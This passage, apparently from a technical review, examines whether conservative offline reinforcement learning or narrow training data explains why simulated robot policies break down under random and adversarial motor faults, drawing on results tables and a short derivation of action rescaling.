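| Offline, medium-expert data | 2,289 / 1,359 / 462 | 9,756 / 7,439 / 1,817 | 4,323 / 3,483 / 1,459 |
| Offline, medium data | 1,733 / 1,389 / 649 | 5,536 / 5,103 / 3,281 | 3,980 / 3,247 / 1,711 |
| Online | 3,039 / 2,036 / 426 | 7,187 / 5,997 / 4,180 | 5,641 / 4,183 / 1,427 |

Two of these figures differ from the published averages, which don't match the results for the individual algorithms. For Hopper with medium-expert data, Ayabe and colleagues report averages of 1,262 under random faults and 700 under adversarial ones, but the three algorithms' results average 1,359 and 462.

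With medium data, the offline policies' adversarial returns were higher than the online average on Hopper and Ant. They were still lower on HalfCheetah, but the gap shrank from 3,585 to 899. The change is even clearer in retained return.

| Robot | Random, offline with medium data | Random, online | Adversarial, offline with medium data | Adversarial, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 80% | 67% | 37% | 14% |
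| HalfCheetah | 92% | 83% | 59% | 58% |
| Ant | 82% | 74% | 43% | 25% |

However, training on medium data instead of expert data roughly halved the nominal return on HalfCheetah. Even under random faults, the policies trained on expert data had a higher return on that robot (7,756 against 5,103), so an operator who expects ordinary wear would still prefer expert data for it.

TD3+BC also trained for 5 million steps on expert data but only 3 million on medium-expert and 2 million on medium. This difference can't explain the overall pattern, because BCQ and IQL trained for 3 million steps on every grade of data and also became more robust.

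The results show that a pessimistic algorithm can produce a fairly robust policy, but they don't show that the pessimism was harmless. Broader data could have helped partly by loosening the constraint on the policy, even with the pessimism setting unchanged. BCQ, for instance, has more actions to choose from when the recordings are more varied.

### Broader data or slower gaits?

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to coverage. But policies trained on medium data also tend to move more slowly, and a slow gait may be harder to destabilise. The faults multiply the command, so a gentle gait with smaller commands would also receive smaller disturbances. A 30 per cent error changes a command of 0.9 by 0.27, but a command of 0.3 by 0.09.

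The medium-expert results support this explanation. Medium-expert data adds expert recordings to the medium data, so it covers at least as many states and actions. Yet in eight of the nine combinations of robot and algorithm, policies trained on the medium data alone were more robust, with a higher adversarial return.

The Hopper data also fits the slower-gait explanation. To measure coverage, Ayabe and colleagues sorted the expert and medium state-action pairs into 100 clusters and checked how evenly each dataset filled them. The medium data was more evenly spread for HalfCheetah and Ant, but the two Hopper datasets were almost equally even. Medium data still raised Hopper's adversarial return from 376 to 649, but this measure of coverage could miss a small number of useful stumbles.

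Other results are hard to explain by speed. On HalfCheetah, switching TD3+BC from expert to medium-expert data barely changed its nominal return (11,713 to 11,729) but raised its adversarial return from 1,227 to 2,273. On Ant, switching to medium-expert data lowered the average nominal return by only 3 per cent and raised the adversarial return from −1,280 to 1,459.

Pessimism and narrow data may both contribute to the fragility. For TD3+BC on HalfCheetah, adding medium data to the expert data raised the adversarial return by 1,046 without lowering the nominal return. Then removing the expert data raised the adversarial return by another 1,295 but halved the nominal return.

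### Why rewriting the recorded commands failed

Ayabe and colleagues also tried to make the expert data more varied by multiplying its recorded commands by random or adversarial faults, while leaving the recorded rewards and next states unchanged. In this experiment, they limited the faults to 30 per cent on all three robots. The table again gives average returns across the three algorithms under nominal physics, random faults and adversarial faults.

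| Training data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original expert data | 2,533 / 1,624 / 376 | 10,814 / 7,756 / 595 | 4,467 / 4,008 / 1,689 |
| Randomly rewritten commands | 2,525 / 1,619 / 444 | 8,687 / 6,260 / 437 | 4,438 / 3,982 / 2,036 |
| Adversarially rewritten commands | 454 / 523 / 333 | 857 / 1,805 / 21 | 1,069 / 1,459 / 233 |

Randomly rewriting the actions in the data changed little, except for a large drop for IQL on HalfCheetah. Adversarial rewriting ruined the policies. Ayabe and colleagues explain that the rewritten data doesn't include the outcomes of the altered actions, so a policy can't learn which corrections work.

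A short calculation shows how misleading such data can be. Suppose a command $a$ in state $s$ led to the next state $s'$ on a healthy robot. Rewriting replaces the record

$$(s,\;a,\;s')\quad\text{with}\quad(s,\;(1+d)\,a,\;s')$$

The new record would be correct only for a robot whose motors have $1/(1+d)$ times their normal strength, which is 143 per cent when $d=-0.3$. A policy that learns from this data gives the command $0.7a$, which is too weak for a robot with normal motors. On a robot with motors at 70 per cent strength, the effective command is only $0.49a$. Compensating for those weak motors would require a command of $a/0.7$, or about $1.43a$, so training on the rewritten data changes the command in the wrong direction.

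The adversarial results fit this account. Policies trained on adversarially rewritten data did badly even on healthy robots, as if they had learned to reproduce the fault. On all three robots, they did better under random faults than with no fault, presumably because some random faults partly cancelled the error they had learned.

Random rewriting did less harm because increases and decreases were equally likely. The state doesn't show which scaling applies to a record, so a policy without memory learns roughly the average command, which is close to the original.

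Dividing the recorded commands by $1+d$ would give correct transitions for a robot with fault $d$, because the command $a/(1+d)$ produces the original torque and therefore the recorded next state. But this requires knowing the fault in advance, and it works only if the new command stays within the motor's limits. It also adds no new states to the data.

### Training further without the cloning term

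In their 2025 fine-tuning study, Ayabe and colleagues removed the constraint instead. They trained a policy with TD3+BC on expert data, then trained it in the simulator for another million steps with plain TD3, which has no cloning term. They ran this second stage without faults, with random faults and with adversarial faults, five times each. The table gives normalized scores under nominal physics, then under adversarial faults.

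| Robot | Before fine-tuning | Practice without faults | Practice with random faults | Practice with adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 / 13.7 | 88.5 / 16.7 | 102.5 / 57.4 | 84.3 / 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 / 12.1 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 89.7 / 55.3 |
| Ant | 119.9 / −21.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 | 134.2 / 56.2 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

On Hopper, removing the constraint and practising on a healthy robot hardly improved the adversarial score, but practising with adversarial faults raised it by almost 70 points. Neither version had a cloning term, so the difference comes from the data the policy learned from.

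Practice without faults helped much more on the other robots, producing about two thirds of the total improvement on HalfCheetah and about half on Ant. That improvement could have come from removing the constraint or from the new experience, since fine-tuning changed both at once.

The high scores after fine-tuning may overstate the policies' robustness. Ayabe and colleagues report in an appendix that they generated the adversarial test faults using the policy from before fine-tuning. A fault tailored to the old gait may do less harm to a new one, and a new search against the fine-tuned policy might find a more harmful fault. This could explain some of the improvement after fine-tuning without faults.

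Even so, the results suggest that fast gaits can also be robust. Ant scored higher without faults after adversarial fine-tuning than before. In a longer experiment, the simulator introduced faults more often when the policy was improving and less often when it was getting worse. After 3 million steps, HalfCheetah scored 93.0 without faults and 75.1 with adversarial faults, so it became much more robust with little loss of speed.

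The policies became robust mainly to the kind of fault they were trained with. In the longer experiment, Ant scored 118.5 under fixed adversarial faults. When the fault changed at every step, it scored 49.6, down from 72.1 before fine-tuning. A policy trained with changing faults scored 97.1 in the same test.

Fine-tuning also improved policies that started with IQL instead of TD3+BC. Training them with SAC for 3 million steps under adversarial faults raised their adversarial scores from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper, from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah and from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant.

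### Keeping the cloning term

An additional experiment in the fine-tuning study comes closest to isolating the constraint's effect. Ayabe and colleagues repeated the adversarial fine-tuning but kept TD3+BC's cloning term and changed nothing else. The policies improved more slowly and finished with slightly lower scores on all three robots.

The constraint therefore did some harm, but the policies still learned to handle faults once they had experience of them. This suggests that the lack of such experience was the larger problem.

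The experiment is still a weak test of offline pessimism. During fine-tuning, the cloning term pulls the policy towards the actions in its stored experience. That store began with no expert data for Hopper and only a small portion of the expert data for the other robots, then filled with new experience. The term therefore mostly kept the policy close to its own recent actions, many of them taken on robots with faults. In offline training, the same term pulls the policy towards an expert's actions on a healthy robot, which could restrict the policy much more.

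Ayabe and colleagues also varied the amount of expert data in the store without the cloning term. On Hopper, the policy did better with less expert data. On HalfCheetah and Ant, some expert data helped, but raising its share above 10 per cent made almost no difference. Recordings from a healthy robot can therefore slow adaptation to faults even without a constraint, but they don't always.

### When a constraint blocks compensation

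Ayabe and colleagues describe conservative offline learning and robustness to action perturbations as "incompatible". They support this with a lemma about learners that must satisfy

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi_b(\cdot|s)\big)\le\epsilon$$

where $D$ measures how far the policy departs from the behavior policy and $\epsilon$ is the largest departure allowed. Suppose that, in some states, maintaining performance under a fault requires a larger departure. The lemma concludes that a learner with this constraint can't generally be expected to learn the necessary compensation from the dataset alone.

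The lemma's proof sketch gives two reasons: the constraint rules out the necessary change, and the data contains no examples of what happens under the fault. The second reason would apply even without a constraint, so the lemma doesn't separate the effect of pessimism from the effect of narrow data.

The missing examples can matter more than the constraint. Suppose an expert's recorded command to one motor is 0.5, and the motor then drops to 70 per cent strength. Full compensation requires a command of about 0.714, for which TD3+BC's cloning penalty is

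$$(0.714-0.5)^2\approx0.046$$

The value term in TD3+BC's objective averages about 2.5, so the stronger command would improve the objective if the critic valued it about 2 per cent more highly. But the critic learned from data on a healthy robot, for which a command of 0.714 is too strong. Nothing in that data would lead it to value that command more highly, however weak the penalty is.

BCQ can adjust a proposed action by at most 0.05, which could prevent the same compensation even with a perfect critic. If all its proposals are close to 0.5, it can't get near 0.714. But if the recorded commands ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, one of the proposals might already be strong enough.

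Ayabe and colleagues acknowledge that robustness may still be possible offline if the dataset already covers the compensating actions. "Incompatible" is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it fits a conservative learner whose narrow data lacks those actions.

Their earlier results also contradict the general claim. BCQ trained on medium Ant data had an average return of 2,597 under adversarial faults, almost the same as the 2,654 of PPO, the best online policy. The medium data may have contained compensating actions or a sturdier gait, but either way a conservative algorithm produced a comparatively robust policy. In Panaganti and colleagues' experiments, RFQI also stayed near the recorded actions and still performed well under several changes in joint properties.

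Some faults would remain difficult even with better data and no pessimism. A motor at 70 per cent strength needs commands 1.43 times the usual size, while one at 130 per cent needs commands 0.77 times the usual size. A policy that sees only the current state can't tell which correction to make. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) addresses a related problem, the uncertainty that a limited dataset leaves. It argues that a fixed policy can do arbitrarily badly in use, however conservative it is, and proposes policies that adapt within an episode.

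### Offline failures without a pessimism penalty

Offline policies can be fragile even when trained without a pessimism penalty. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* using DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy on the model's predictions. They trained one agent online, then trained offline copies on the experience it had collected. One type of copy received the same batches of data in the same order, and differed from the online agent only in its random starting weights and in not collecting its own data.

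Across 31 tasks involving robots and simple games, the offline copies generally did worse than the online agents and reached more unfamiliar states. In a small maze, the median location on the online agent's path appeared 650 times in the data, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the two types of offline copy.

The same dataset can therefore cover one policy well and another poorly. The online agent had visited the places where its model was wrong and corrected its mistakes. The copies made different mistakes, which the data didn't correct. Adding data from deliberate exploration reduced the problem. Practice in the environment also helped. An agent that chose when to practise matched the online agent using 6 per cent as many steps as the dataset contained.

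Chen, Shi and colleagues studied unfamiliar states, not changed physics such as weak motors. They also didn't test a pessimistic version of the copies, which might have stayed closer to the data and done better.

### Broader data doesn't always help a conservative learner

Pessimism can affect how much a learner benefits from varied data. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments that added recordings of other tasks to a dataset on which the algorithms already worked well. The extra data lowered the scores of TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC, which, like IQL, copies recorded actions in proportion to their estimated value. On a simulated humanoid, all three lost more than half their performance, even with each algorithm tuned for each dataset. Plain TD3, which has no constraint, benefited from the extra data.

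One possible reason is that a cloning constraint also pulls the policy towards actions that suit the wrong task. Ayabe and colleagues avoided this problem because they used recordings from only one task for each robot. Their results don't imply that adding just any data would make a conservative policy more robust.

In other settings, conservative learners benefit from mixed data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares behavior cloning, CQL and another offline method on new tasks for teams of agents. After training on recordings of mixed quality, at least one of the two offline methods beat behavior cloning in each environment. CQL did best where data quality varied most and was weaker where most of the data came from experts.

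The paper contrasts this result with that of Mediratta and colleagues, who found that cloning did better on new game levels, and attributes the difference to their expert data. That can't be the whole explanation, because cloning also did better on new levels when they mixed in recordings from a weaker agent.

The single-robot and multi-agent experiments show that the effect of pessimism depends on the data, so a measurement on one dataset may not apply to another. Neither set of experiments changed the physics. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier observation that sufficiently varied data may reduce the need for pessimism.

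### Varying the strength of pessimism

The most direct way to separate the two causes would be to train policies with different amounts of pessimism on the same data and test them under changed physics. In *DOMAIN*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of pessimism and tested policies under changed physics, but in separate experiments. Their algorithm, which builds on CQL, generates extra transitions with a learned model of the dynamics and lowers the values of those that the model probably got wrong. A weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this pessimism.

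The table gives normalized scores under nominal physics, averaged over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

| Data | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 33 | 60 | 51 | 67 |
| Medium-replay | 42 | 87 | 76 | 78 |
| Medium-expert | 25 | 39 | 69 | 106 |

On average, the strongest pessimism worked best with the medium and medium-expert data. A weight of 0.5 worked best with the medium-replay data, which is more varied. Liu and colleagues explain that narrow data requires a stronger penalty, but too strong a penalty limits the policy when the data is diverse.

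These results also show why it is hard to test pessimism's effect on robustness by removing it. With $\lambda=0.1$ and medium-expert data, Hopper scored 10.2 and Walker2d 8.6 on the unchanged robot. Policies that perform this badly can't show whether less pessimism would help with a weak motor.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied gravity from 0.5 to 5 times its normal value and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times. The policies coped with small changes but did much worse with large ones. HalfCheetah was more sensitive to gravity and Hopper to friction. Because Liu and colleagues did not vary $\lambda$, the test doesn't show whether more or less pessimism would have helped.

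*Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) varies pessimism about the dynamics instead. It tests RFQI, which trains policies for worst-case dynamics, on a simulated reaching arm with altered joint stiffness. The paper tries values of RFQI's radius $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 but lists only the best one for each version: 0.1 for ordinary RFQI and 0.5 for a version that uses data from a policy trained in a learned model. Both versions outperformed their non-robust counterparts. Since $\rho$ controls pessimism about the dynamics, its best value doesn't show how pessimism about unfamiliar actions affects robustness.

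Weltevrede and colleagues varied the amount of pessimism about actions in their two-joint arm experiment, but they tested new positions, not new physics. As the largest underestimate grew from 0.01 to 10, the test return rose from 0.76 to 0.99 with an even pattern of pessimism and fell from 0.76 to 0.23 with an uneven one. At the strongest uneven setting, the return at the training positions also dropped, to 0.51, so not all of the loss came from poor generalization.

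An extra training term also improved generalization without weakening the pessimism. IQL trained on expert data from one position had a test return of 0.49, which rose to 0.98 when the term required the same action after a rotation of the arm. This method relied on knowing that rotating the arm doesn't change the correct action, so it can't replace missing data from a weak motor, which does change the correct action.
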